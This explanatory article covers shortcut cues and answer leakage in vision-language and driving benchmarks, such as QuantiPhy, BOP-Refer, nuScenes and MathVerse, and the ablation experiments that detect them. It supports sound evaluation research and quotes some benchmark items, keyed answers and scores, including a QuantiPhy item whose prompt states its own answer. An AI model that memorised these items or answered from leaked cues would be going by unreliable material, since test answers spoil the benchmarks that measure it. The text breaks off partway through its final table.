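# Shortcut cues in vision-language benchmarks: auxiliary metadata, answer leakage and checks that the image is enough

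## What a visual question is supposed to test, and how text can answer it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items. Each item has an image or video, a question about it, sometimes a list of answer options, and a keyed answer, the one counted as correct. People tend to read a high score as a sign that the model understood the images or video.

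A VLM can answer a visual question correctly without using the image, because its language model has already learned a great deal about the world from text. If the question is about the height of a refrigerator in a photograph, the model can give a sensible figure from the usual dimensions of kitchen appliances. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and uses the term "exploitable non-visual shortcut" for any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task about visual understanding. The word "shortcut" alone is slightly broader and covers any cue that yields the right answer without the visual reasoning the designers wanted to test. A caption printed inside the photograph can be a shortcut, because a model that copies it uses the image but skips the reasoning.

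A shortcut can come from the model or from the test item. In the refrigerator example, the model relies on a prior, its knowledge from training of how large refrigerators usually are, and nothing in the item gives the answer away. Answer leakage is a fault in the item itself, where the question, the options, the accompanying data or writing inside the image reveals the keyed answer or strongly narrows the possibilities.

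### Where items and their numbers come from

Writing thousands of questions by hand is slow, so many designers start from scenes that somebody has already measured. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, did this to build VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. They converted three datasets of 3D-scanned rooms to one format that lists each room's size, the number of objects of each kind and a bounding box around each object. A program then filled in question templates from these records. To ask about chairs, for example, it inserts "chair" into "How many {category}(s) are in this room?" and looks up the count. For a question about an object's size, the keyed answer is the longest side of its bounding box. The program generated seven of the eight question types this way, and people wrote out the routes for the eighth, which is about finding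 a way through the room.

Templates make it easy to produce uniform questions. The uniformity is also a weakness, because the answers to one template can be concentrated on a few values. Brown and colleagues found that more than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2".

In the other common method, a generator model receives the records and writes the question in free language. BOP-Refer (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can locate the objects that a phrase such as "the biggest mug" picks out. Two VLMs wrote the phrases, each using the photograph and a scene graph, a structured list of every object's depth, visible fraction, size rank and relations to its neighbours. The models under test get only the photograph, the phrase and, when they must locate the object in 3D, the camera's parameters. A generator that has depth values could write "the mug farther from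 the camera" about two mugs that look equally far away in the picture, and the correct answer would then depend on information that the picture doesn't show. Hodan and colleagues screened for ambiguous phrases with another model and then with human reviewers.

The prompt can also include the measurements used to produce the answer key. Auxiliary metadata is information about the scene or the recording that the designers supply as text beside the image, such as the camera's focal length, an object's distance, a vehicle's speed or a reference size. Questions that ask for an answer in metres often can't be answered without such metadata, but it becomes a problem when it gives more information than the question needs.

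### Needing the image and having enough in it

Whether an item tests vision depends on two separate properties. Visual necessity means that nobody can answer the item reliably without the image. Visual sufficiency means that the image and the question together give enough information to determine the answer marked correct. An item can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

| Image necessary? | Image sufficient? | Example item | Reason |
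|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Photograph of a wall clock: "What time does the clock show?" | Any time is possible until one looks at the hands. |
| Yes | No | Photograph of a plain box on a bare floor: "How wide is the box, in centimetres?" | Boxes come in all sizes, and nothing in the scene sets the scale. |
| No | Yes | Labelled diagram of photosynthesis: "Which gas do leaves take in?" | The label gives the answer, but so does school biology. |
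| No | No | Photograph of an empty football pitch: "How many players does each team field?" | The answer is general knowledge, and the pitch does not show it. |

A model will fail the box item without the photograph, but this doesn't show that the item tests vision, because a careful model will also fail with the photograph. Removing images can show whether the image is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient. A low score on such items may reflect bad questions more than poor vision.

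*FineVision* (2025), which describes an open collection of training data for VLMs, uses separate prompts to rate how much a question depends on visual information and how well the image supports an answer, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The lowest grade for image support covers unrelated, corrupted and blank images. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tests whether visual information is sufficient by giving a model only certain crops of an image, with instructions to use no outside knowledge and to reply "I don't know" if the crops are not enough.

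Real data contains failures of both kinds. *VisNec* (2026), a method for scoring how much the image contributes to a training example, includes a question about which part of the picture a happy woman is in. The keyed answer is "Left", but there is no woman in the picture. Another question, "Is the cow's horn large or small?", can be answered almost entirely from general knowledge.

### One photograph, two sizes

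The box in the table fails for a geometric reason that applies to every single photograph. Suppose an object of real width S faces a simple pinhole camera at distance Z. Its image is w pixels wide, and the camera's focal length f, also in pixels, sets the magnification. By similar triangles w/f = S/Z, which gives

S = wZ/f

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the box is 100 pixels wide in the photograph. Its width S is then one tenth of its distance Z. The box could be 8 cm wide at 0.8 m, 16 cm wide at 1.6 m, or have any other width and distance in the same proportion, and looking more carefully cannot tell these apart. If the focal length isn't given, then size, distance and focal length are all unknown. Hodan and colleagues therefore put the camera's parameters into the prompt. That leaves the ambiguity between size and distance, which they expect a model to resolve largely from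 learned knowledge of typical object sizes. The numbers in this example are realistic for their benchmark, where the median object is an 8 cm cube at 78 cm.

Now suppose that the prompt supplies both f and Z = 0.8 m. The answer is then 100 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.08 m. The question is now answerable and fair, and it still requires the image, because the text doesn't give the 100 and the model has to find the box and measure it.

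Suppose the prompt also supplies w = 100 pixels. The question then requires only one multiplication and one division, which a model can do equally well without the image. A pixel width is a number that somebody has already computed from the image or its annotations, and it can slip into a prompt without looking like an answer. A bounding box that runs from x = 450 to x = 550 gives the same information after one subtraction.

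A known size elsewhere in the scene can take the place of the distance. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in QuantiPhy, a benchmark about the sizes, speeds and accelerations of moving objects. Each item comes with one numeric prior, a known value that fixes the scale. In a sample item on the project page by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), the prior is that billiard balls are 57.4 mm across, and the question is about the speed of the orange ball at one second. If a ball spans, say, 41 pixels, each pixel covers 1.4 mm, and a ball that moves 300 pixels per second is travelling at 42 cm/s. This 1.4 mm per pixel is Z/f in the formula above, so the model doesn't need Z and f separately, but it does need to measure the ball's width and speed in pixels from the video.

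This method works while everything moves in a plane parallel to the image. When an object moves toward or away from the camera, Z changes and the scale changes with it. Li and colleagues therefore also supply some distances from the camera for those scenes.

### Numbers that determine the answer and numbers that narrow it

Those extra distances can give away the answer. One of the sample questions in QuantiPhy's supplementary material is about a basketball's distance from the camera at 1.2 seconds, and its prompt lists that distance as 1.5640 m. The keyed answer is 1.565 m, and the sample responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and CogVLM2 Video are both 1.564. A second item has the same fault at 1.8 seconds. Li and colleagues rule out questions of exactly this form for their simulated scenes, but they evidently did not apply the rule to every item, and both examples are still in the supplement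 to the published version, *QuantiPhy* (2026). The two examples come from a selection of 34, so they do not show how common the fault is across the benchmark's 3,355 questions.

In the basketball item the text determines the answer. More often it only narrows it. *GeoPID* (2026) draws this line when it sorts multiple-choice questions into four categories according to the evidence they require:

- the text, together with general knowledge, is enough to establish the correct option;
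- the text makes a reader lean towards the correct option without being certain;
- the text mainly points to something that one must observe in the image;
- the text supplies real information, but one must combine it with the image.

A good item with metadata belongs in the last category. The box question belongs there when the text supplies f and Z, but adding w moves it to the first category.

Text that narrows the answer without giving it is harder to spot, because each number looks harmless. Another QuantiPhy example gives the length of a yellow car, 5.67 m, and asks for its width. The text does not state the width, which is 2.43 m, but cars have fairly standard proportions, so a model that knows the length can guess a width near 2 m without seeing the video. The distance in the box example also narrows the answer somewhat. If the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide, it covers only 0.8 m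 of the scene at that distance, so a box that fits inside the frame cannot be wider than that. Answer options can narrow the answer too. VSI-Bench also provides multiple-choice options for its numerical questions. A program samples them from a range around the true value, so anyone who reads them learns the rough size of the answer.

Whether a model takes a shortcut when it supplies a remembered size depends on how it uses that size. Yang and colleagues regard knowing that a drinks can is about 12 cm tall, and judging other objects against it, as part of spatial reasoning. The model still has to compare the can with those objects in the image. In the refrigerator example, the remembered size is itself the answer, so the model doesn't need to measure anything in the image.

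### Why the scoring rule matters

Narrowing would matter less if only exact answers earned credit. Numerical benchmarks cannot work like that, since even a careful measurement from video will be slightly off. VSI-Bench introduced mean relative accuracy (MRA), which gives partial credit for coming close. For a prediction ŷ and a true value y, one computes the relative error |ŷ − y| / |y| and compares it with ten tolerances:

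MRA = (number of thresholds θ for which |ŷ − y| / |y| < 1 − θ) / 10

VSI-Bench and QuantiPhy use the same metric name and formula, but their scores are not comparable because their thresholds θ differ. Each tolerance is 1 − θ. VSI-Bench's thresholds run from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so its tolerances run from 0.5 down to 0.05. QuantiPhy's thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.95, so its tolerances run from 0.9 down to 0.05.

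| Relative error of the answer | Score with QuantiPhy's tolerances | Score with VSI-Bench's tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 26% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 42% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0 |

The two sets of tolerances agree on precise answers but differ on rough guesses, which a model produces when it has a remembered prior and no measurement. A guess that is 42% off passes five of QuantiPhy's tolerances (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5) but only two of VSI-Bench's (0.5 and 0.45). The rule can also penalize an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. If the ambiguous box is 16 cm wide and a model answers 8 cm, the error is 50% and QuantiPhy's tolerances award 0.4. If the box is 8 cm wide and the model answers 16 cm, the error is 100% and the score is zero under either set.

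Published descriptions of QuantiPhy differ on which tolerances it uses. The paper's main text and the QuantiPhy (2026) competition page give the wide set, while the supplement and the project page give VSI-Bench's thresholds. A worked example in the supplement points to the wide set. ChatGPT-5.1, given the yellow car's length but no video, estimated the car's width at 1.8 m, which is 26% too low. The supplement lists the score as 0.7, whereas VSI-Bench's tolerances would have given 0.5. The model therefore earned 70% of the credit for a video question from one number in the prompt and general knowledge of car proportions.

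## Experiments that add a number to the prompt

Close reading is enough to catch a leak like the one in QuantiPhy's basketball item, but an experiment works better for subtler leaks across thousands of items. The experimenter runs a model on the same items under four conditions, with the image present or absent and some extra text present or absent, and records the accuracy for each.

| | Extra text absent | Extra text present |
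|---|---|---|
| Image absent | A | B |
| Image present | C | D |

The extra text can be a distance, a focal length, a car's speed or a written hint. A is the model's score with only the question and its options, B is the score with the extra text added, C is the score with the image added instead, and D is the score with both. Leakage is B − A, the amount the extra text raises the score without the image. D − C is the amount it raises the score with the image. D − B is the amount the image raises the score when the extra text is already in the prompt, and if it is close to zero, the image is redundant. If A is above the score of random guessing, the question and its options contain clues to the answer.

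We can see why C and D are not enough on their own by considering how a model that measures perfectly and never guesses would handle the box photograph from the previous section.

| Extra text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal length and distance | fails | fails | fails | solves |
| Focal length, distance and pixel width | fails | solves | fails | solves |

In both rows the model fails with the photograph alone and succeeds when the extra text is added. Only condition B separates the distance, which makes the question answerable, from the pixel width, which the model would otherwise have to measure from the image.

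### A written hint under all four conditions

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, report results for all four conditions. They trained a small VLM to write a short hint for each question, which directs a larger model to the relevant part of the image without revealing the answer. The hints could have leaked answers, because the model that wrote the training hints had seen the correct ones. Questions in the main test set, A-OKVQA, combine a photograph with general knowledge and offer four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

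| Model | A: question only | B: question and hint | C: question and image | D: question, image and hint | B − A | D − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.83% | 53.19% | 78.25% | 84.28% | 2.36 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49.00% | 53.54% | 82.88% | 90.57% | 4.54 | 7.69 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50.66% | 54.41% | 84.37% | 88.12% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that leakage does not explain most of the benefit, noting that B is 24 to 44 points below D across their four benchmarks. That gap is weak evidence because most of it comes from the photograph itself. Claude 4.5 Haiku gains 27 points from the photograph without any hint. The last two columns are better evidence, and they give less support to the conclusion for A-OKVQA, where the hint adds exactly as much for GPT-5 Nano without the image as with it.

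The other three benchmarks support the conclusion better. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the hint helped more with the image than without it. For example, on RealWorldQA, a set of mostly driving scenes, hints raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 11.5 points with the image and 3.0 points without it.

A hint may give away the answer to a question that the model can already answer from the photograph. Such a hint raises B without raising D, so subtracting one gain from the other doesn't isolate the part that is free of leakage. Leakage of 3.75 points therefore means that the hints carry information about the answers, not that 3.75 points of the final score come from leaked answers.

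One of the published hints suggests how a hint can leak the answer without stating it. The question is who three people are, and the options are visitors, customers, firefighters and passengers. They are sitting in a red vehicle with a fire department's name on it, and Claude 4.5 Haiku first answered "firefighters". The hint is to check for uniforms or "just casual summer clothes and sunglasses", and to focus on the people more than on the truck's branding. The correct answer is "visitors". The hint doesn't state this, but a reader without the photograph could guess that "firefighters" is the tempting mistake. Hou and colleagues read 100 hints and found none that revealed or entailed the answer, so the small rise from A to B is a kind of leakage that careful reading missed.

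In a control, the hint writer looked at the wrong photograph while the larger model saw the right one. Accuracy fell to 74.85%, 81.40% and 84.02% for the three models, slightly below their scores without a hint. A hint must therefore match the picture the larger model sees to be useful. The control doesn't rule out leakage, though, because a hint written from the wrong picture wouldn't leak the right answer either.

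### What a distance does for 3D boxes

A much smaller addition has a much larger effect in BOP-Refer, the benchmark in which a model locates the objects that a phrase describes. In its 3D task, the model returns a box in metres around each target. Hodan and colleagues score the boxes with average precision (AP), which rewards finding the targets without adding false ones. In the strict version, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold. The overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and the score is averaged over ten thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50.

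They then changed the prompt in one respect at a time for a strong model from each of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Prompt | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Without the camera's parameters | 6.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| With each target's true 2D box | 14.2% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| With each target's true distance | 58.7% | 49.5% | 60.1% |

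Adding one distance per target to the prompt multiplied the scores by 5 to 20. GPT-6 Astra, the weakest of the three models with the standard prompt, became the strongest. A looser score, based on how far the corners of the predicted box are from the true corners, rose by a smaller factor because it started higher. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 39.4% to 90.6%.

The geometry of a single photograph accounts for most of this. The models locate the target accurately in the image. The direction from the camera to their boxes is off by a median of about 0.6 degrees, or less than a centimetre sideways at the benchmark's typical distance of 78 cm, so the true 2D box hardly helps. Their distance estimates are worse, with a median error of 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 18% for GPT-6 Astra. For an 8 cm cube at 78 cm, even a perfectly sized and oriented box needs a distance error below 6.3% to reach an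 overlap of 0.25. Once the distance is in the prompt, the model can also work out the object's size from its width in pixels. The remaining errors in size and orientation keep the strict score near 50 or 60%.

Two specialist 3D detectors are a useful comparison because they accept a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel. When Hodan and colleagues gave one of them, Boxer, the true 2D boxes but no depth map, it scored 22.4% on the looser measure. It reached about 30% with depth that another program had estimated from the same photograph, and 79.6% with depth from a physical sensor. The sensor resolves the ambiguity between size and distance because it adds a measurement from outside the photograph, which an estimated depth map does not.

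Hodan and colleagues ran no condition without the image, so they have only C and D. Their experiment shows that distance is the information the models lack, but it doesn't measure how much of the task a blind model could do with the phrase, the camera's parameters and the distance.

A model given the distance but no image could probably do little, because the target could lie anywhere on a sphere around the camera. If the model guesses a direction that is 10 degrees off for an 8 cm object about 80 cm away, its box lands about 14 cm from the object and the overlap is zero. Guessing would work better on photographs with the target in the centre. A list of distances also reveals how many targets there are, which matters for the 247 of the 1,400 test queries that refer to several objects. Neither effect is likely to produce scores near 60%, but measuring the leak would require a run without the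 images.

Such a run could also help explain a puzzling standard result. One of the nine source datasets, ITODD, shows industrial parts, and the camera's distance from them barely varies. On the looser measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 71.1% there and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 21.1%. Their median distance errors are 2% and 21%. Hodan and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have learned the distance from public ITODD data. If so, it already has the helpful number from training, and its score on those images is weaker evidence of its visual ability. Asking the model for the distance with the photograph blanked out would test this directly.

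### Driving by speed alone

The clearest case of metadata replacing vision comes from 2023 research on self-driving cars, which used specialized planning networks instead of VLMs. The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A planner receives the camera images and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The evaluation is "open-loop", meaning that a program compares the predicted path with the human driver's, and the prediction never moves the car. The main score is the L2 error, the average distance in metres between the two paths.

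In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that uses no camera images. It is a small network that takes 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings in the last four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, about 20% lower than the 0.37 m of VAD-Base, a strong camera-based planner. VAD-Base collided slightly less often, in 0.14% of cases against 0.19%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

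Zhai and colleagues added the inputs step by step. The past path alone gave an error of 0.97 m. Acceleration brought it down to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m.

Following common practice, a program sets the command to "left" or "right" if the car moves more than 2 m to that side during the next three seconds. The planner has to predict those same three seconds, so the command roughly summarizes the correct answer, which is answer leakage in the strict sense. VAD-Base received the command too, so the comparison between the two planners is fair, but the command lowers the error of both for a reason unrelated to seeing the road.

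Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They left out the car's past path, which they regarded as possible label leakage because a human driver had produced it. They also retrained existing planners without ego status, the field's term for the car's own velocity, acceleration and turning rate. Their results cover three of the four conditions.

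| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Average L2 error | Collisions | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-Base, ego status removed | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, a small network | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | no | speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The third row suggests that ego status alone accounts for nearly all of the performance of the planner that combines it with cameras. The first two rows can't reveal this, because they show only that a camera-based planner does far better with ego status. The cameras add nothing measurable on L2 error. Even the last row, which involves no learning, has a lower L2 error than the camera-only planner.

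Each row in this comparison is a separate system, so the cameras might still matter inside VAD-Base. To test this, Li and colleagues kept a trained VAD-Base fixed and replaced its camera images with blanks. Its object detection and road mapping collapsed, but its planned paths got only slightly worse. When they changed the speed input instead, the paths changed a great deal, and at 100 m/s they became absurd. The blank-image test is the stronger evidence of a shortcut, because a good planner should react to its speed, and a strange plan at 100 m/s (360 km/h) is not by itself a sign of a shortcut.

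This is largely because the car drives more or less straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, and continuing at the current speed is nearly always right in those cases. The usual scores also don't penalise some bad plans. On the kerb measure that Li and colleagues added, shown in the last column, Ego-MLP does worse than UniAD, another camera-based planner. UniAD hits a kerb in 1.59% of its paths when it has ego status.

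Later work has tried to redesign the planners. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that many planners can ignore the scene because they mix ego status into the camera features early. Their system makes one plan from a representation of the scene that excludes ego status and another that relies on the car's motion, then weighs the two. They report less dependence on ego status and the best open-loop results on nuScenes. Good open-loop scores are weak evidence of reduced dependence, since a planner can get them without using the camera images. They also tested the system in Bench2Drive, a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next, and where a planner that ignores the road should find it much harder to score well.

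VLMs have a similar problem when answering driving questions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests 12 VLMs on driving questions with clean images, corrupted images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers from general knowledge or cues in the text, especially when the images were degraded or missing. Because this shortcut is in the language, removing the car's speed from the input would not prevent it.

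### Problem text that repeats the diagram

Text in a mathematics benchmark can also make the image unnecessary. Suppose an item shows a triangle on a grid and reads, "A triangle has corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8). How long is its longest side?" A model can work out the answer, 10, from the text alone. If the designer moves the coordinates from the text to the drawing, the question becomes "How long is the longest side?" The model then has to read the corners off the grid, so the item tests vision as well as the same mathematics.

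*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,612 problems with diagrams, each in six versions that vary how much information is in the text and in the diagram. One version has the full text and the diagram, another has the full text without the diagram, and another puts the whole problem in the image. Most models of the time relied heavily on the text, and some did better without the diagram than with it.

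Of the four conditions, D is the full text with the diagram and B is the full text without it. If the two scores are close, the diagram contributes nothing that the text lacks. Scores on the versions with shorter text are harder to interpret, because a model that loses points when the coordinates move into the drawing may have trouble reading the drawing, or it may reason less well from numbers it reads from an image. The drop shows that the model depended on the text, but not which of these is the cause.

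### Legitimate context or a way around the image

Researchers disagree about supplying metadata to models. Hodan and colleagues defend giving the model the camera's parameters, both on geometric grounds and because phones, robots and headsets already have them. The same defence applies to a car's speed, which a photograph taken through the windscreen doesn't show but every real car's speedometer does. Others object that a model will use whatever input is easiest. Tang and colleagues describe planners that "drive by inertia" and would fail when a fast car has to swerve around a sudden obstacle. Li and colleagues accept that ego status helps planning but think it unsafe to depend on it alone.

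The experiments support giving models the camera's parameters. Removing them lowers the scores of all three models, and a focal length alone is not enough to locate an object. But BOP-Refer's photographs come from nine datasets with their own cameras, so a model familiar with those datasets could in principle recognize one by its parameters and recall the usual distances. Giving the models the parameters without the image and asking them to guess the distance would show whether they do this.

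Speed is as realistic an input as focal length, yet planners on nuScenes still used it in place of the cameras. A model that knows the focal length still has to find the object and measure it, but a planner that knows its speed on a straight, empty road, as in most of nuScenes, has nothing left to work out. Realism is a good reason to include a number in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the benchmark still tests vision. Li and colleagues warn that results on nuScenes would remain unreliable even without ego status, which includes speed.

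The distances in BOP-Refer are harder to classify because whether they are a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. A robot with a range sensor would have them, so they are reasonable inputs for a test of how well it fits boxes to objects. But BOP-Refer is meant to test whether a model can judge 3D position from one photograph, so the distance is part of the correct answer. Hodan and colleagues use it only to find out where the models go wrong. The triangle's coordinates are likewise reasonable inputs for a test of geometry but a shortcut in a test of reading diagrams.

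The nuScenes driving command comes from the path that the car went on to drive. It resembles a navigation system's instruction to turn left, which is a legitimate input because it comes from a planned route. The command's name doesn't reveal this difference, so one has to check how each number was computed and whether the answer was used to compute it.

Averages can also overstate or understate the effect of metadata. Ego-MLP matches the camera-based planners on a dataset that is three-quarters straight driving, but cameras should matter most in the remaining quarter. A designer who keeps the speed in the prompt can compare B and D separately for turns, obstacles and straight roads. The image needs to improve results in the groups where the metadata doesn't determine the answer.

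## Experiments that withhold the video or falsify the number

When a prompt already includes a number, an experimenter can remove the video, or keep the video and make the number false. Any score a model keeps without the video must come from the text and the model's general knowledge. An answer that stays the same when the number changes can't depend on the number. Li and colleagues ran both tests on QuantiPhy, their benchmark of 3,355 questions about 569 videos, most of them two or three seconds long.

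### From one number to another

As in the billiard-ball example from the first section, a model uses the single size, speed or acceleration given in the prompt to find the scale in metres per pixel, then uses that scale to convert a second measurement from pixels to real units.

The yellow car from the same section is an example where this works. Its length is 5.67 m and the question is about its width. In a demonstration where ChatGPT-5.1 could use image-processing tools, it measured the car as 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide. The scale is 5.67 / 135 = 0.042 metres per pixel, so the estimated width is 58 × 0.042 = 2.44 m. The true width is 2.43 m.

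Some prompts supply an acceleration instead, which makes the measurement harder because the model has to find the object in at least three frames. For example, a prompt might give a falling basketball's acceleration as 9.8 m/s² and ask for its diameter. If the ball is 100, 105 and 120 pixels down the image at intervals of 0.1 seconds, it moves 5 pixels and then 15, which is an acceleration of 10 / 0.1² = 1,000 pixels/s². The scale is therefore 0.0098 metres per pixel, and a ball 24 pixels across is 23.5 cm wide. If the model places the ball at 104 pixels instead of 105 in the middle frame, the acceleration becomes 1,200 pixels/s² and the estimated diameter falls to 19.6 cm.

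A model that remembers how big a basketball is avoids all of this, and QuantiPhy's design usually makes the remembered size correct. Of the 569 videos, 300 are computer renderings, and Li and colleagues gave the objects in them realistic sizes and speeds wherever they could. There are a few exceptions, including a scene where they enlarged a cup and an ice cube tenfold because at normal size the cube would fall past the camera in about one frame.

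### Taking the video away

For the first test, Li and colleagues took 161 questions in which everything moves parallel to the image, removed the video and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows mean relative accuracy (MRA, the partial-credit score from the first section) for eight of their 21 models. The last two columns are for tests described later.

| Model | Video and number | Number only | Video and false number | Video and number, step by step |
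|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 24.9 | 12.0 | 21.0 |

Li and colleagues call the differences between the first two columns "modest" for most models, including ChatGPT-5.1, the two Gemini models and Qwen3-VL-32B. But those four lose 13 to 17 points, or between a quarter and a third of their scores. "Modest" is a fair description of Grok 4.1, which loses 3 points. More strikingly, Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps three quarters of its score on questions about sizes, speeds and accelerations in a particular video without seeing anything move.

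The test covers two of the four conditions from the previous section, the number without the video and the number with it. Nobody ran the question alone, so we can't tell how much of ChatGPT-5.1's 39.0 comes from the number and how much from the question. The number may not matter much for the car's width, since a model that has learned typical car widths would probably answer just under 2 m without it.

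ChatGPT-5 scored 16.6 points higher on QuantiPhy without the video. This probably has more to do with how the model answered than with what it saw. QuantiPhy's standard prompt requires a number without explanation, and one published ChatGPT-5 response is 0 m/s² for an astronaut who was accelerating at 3.6 m/s². With the same videos and a step-by-step procedure, the model scored 53.7. The scoring rule may also contribute, because QuantiPhy's averages include only the questions for which a model produced a usable number. If a model declines the hard questions when it has no video, its average covers only the easier ones.

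The wide tolerances explain part of what remains. A model whose answers were all off by 50 to 60% would score 40 with QuantiPhy's tolerances and zero with VSI-Bench's tighter ones. So ChatGPT-5.1 could have scored its 39.0 with answers that were typically about half the true value. Without new model runs, rescoring the saved answers with VSI-Bench's tolerances would show how much of the blind scores depends on the wider ones.

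Some remembered answers are close enough to pass even a fairly strict tolerance. One lab video shows a basketball that is 23.2 cm across. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-3-Mini, one of the weakest models in the benchmark, both answered 23.9 cm, the diameter of a regulation men's ball. The error is 3%, so both earned full marks. Both models had the video, but their answer looks like a remembered fact about basketballs rather than a measurement of this one.

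### What people score

People who watched the videos averaged 55.6 on the full benchmark, and ChatGPT-5.1, the best model, scored 53.1. Scores above the human average are possible because, once the prompt fixes the scale, a program that tracks an object frame by frame can compute a nearly exact answer for planar motion.

The participants mostly judged by eye. Each person watched 18 videos and could replay them and do calculations, but could only jump to whole seconds. That is a severe handicap when the clip lasts two or three seconds and the question is about a ball's speed at 1.5 seconds. The best participants still scored about 72. A model that matches the human average may therefore be doing no better than a person estimating by eye, even though it receives every frame.

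### Changing the number

For the second test, Li and colleagues kept the video and multiplied the number in the prompt by ten factors between 0.001 and 700. Suppose the factor is 5, so the prompt now gives the yellow car's length as 28.35 m. The video is still consistent with this, because a car five times as large, filmed from five times as far away and moving five times as fast, would produce the same pixels. The correct width is now 12.15 m instead of 2.43 m. A model that measures and multiplies can calculate either width equally easily, so its score should not fall.

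The scores fall, but less uniformly than the paper's text suggests. Li and colleagues write that most models lose 80% of their score and that even the strongest loses 70%. In their results, the loss ranges from 13% for ChatGPT-5 to 77% for Phi-4-Multimodal, with a median of about half. Only five of the 21 models lose more than 70%, and none loses 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on these 161 questions, loses 51%. The organisers of the QuantiPhy competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference go further and write that the top model "collapses entirely" when the numbers are changed, but ChatGPT-5.1's score falls steeply from 56.1 to 15.4, not to zero.

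The difference matters because Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers stay close to real-world sizes and speeds whatever number the prompt gives. A model that always did this would score about 1, because its answers would be wrong by a factor of at least 5 and would pass any of the ten tolerances only when the factor was exactly 5, an 80% error. The eight models in the table scored between 11.6 and 34.0, so they must have adjusted their answers on a good share of the questions. If we assume that each answer either ignored the new number or followed it with the model's usual accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it about half the time and ChatGPT-5.1 about a quarter.

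It is also debatable whether following the number is always the right behaviour. Li and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning on a prompt that gave the yellow car's length as 5,670 m, and published two conflicting accounts. According to the paper, the model judged the length implausible, gave up on measuring and used the typical proportions of a car instead. According to the project page, it carried the absurd length through its arithmetic, and Li and colleagues criticise it for not noticing. But the test rewards carrying the length through, even though a user who typed 5,670 instead of 5.67 would prefer a model that questions the length.

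### A rerun with newer models

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, repeated the test in August 2026 on eight models, three of which were not in the original study. They used the 159 questions in QuantiPhy's public validation set, which come from only 24 videos. *NICE FACT* (2026), a study of six open models, also uses the public questions, because the competition's organisers withhold the answers to the rest.

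Tan and colleagues made three changes. They used the system message to tell the model to trust the supplied values "even when they differ from typical real-world magnitudes", so that it would not treat a car's huge size as a typing error. They let the model reason before it answered. They also multiplied every supplied quantity by the same factor, including the distances from the camera that accompany QuantiPhy's 3D questions. If a prompt makes the ball ten times larger but leaves it 1.4 m from the camera, no possible scene matches the video, and the question has no correct answer. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only planar scenes.

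They also measured how the answer changes with the supplied number, which is more direct than comparing scores. For each question, they plotted the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of the factor applied to the number and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means that the answer grows in proportion to the supplied number, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't change. With a slope of 0.7, a tenfold change in the number changes the answer about fivefold.

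| Model | MRA with the number × 0.01 | MRA with the true number | MRA with the number × 100 | Median slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 52.6 | 29.8 | 0.90 |
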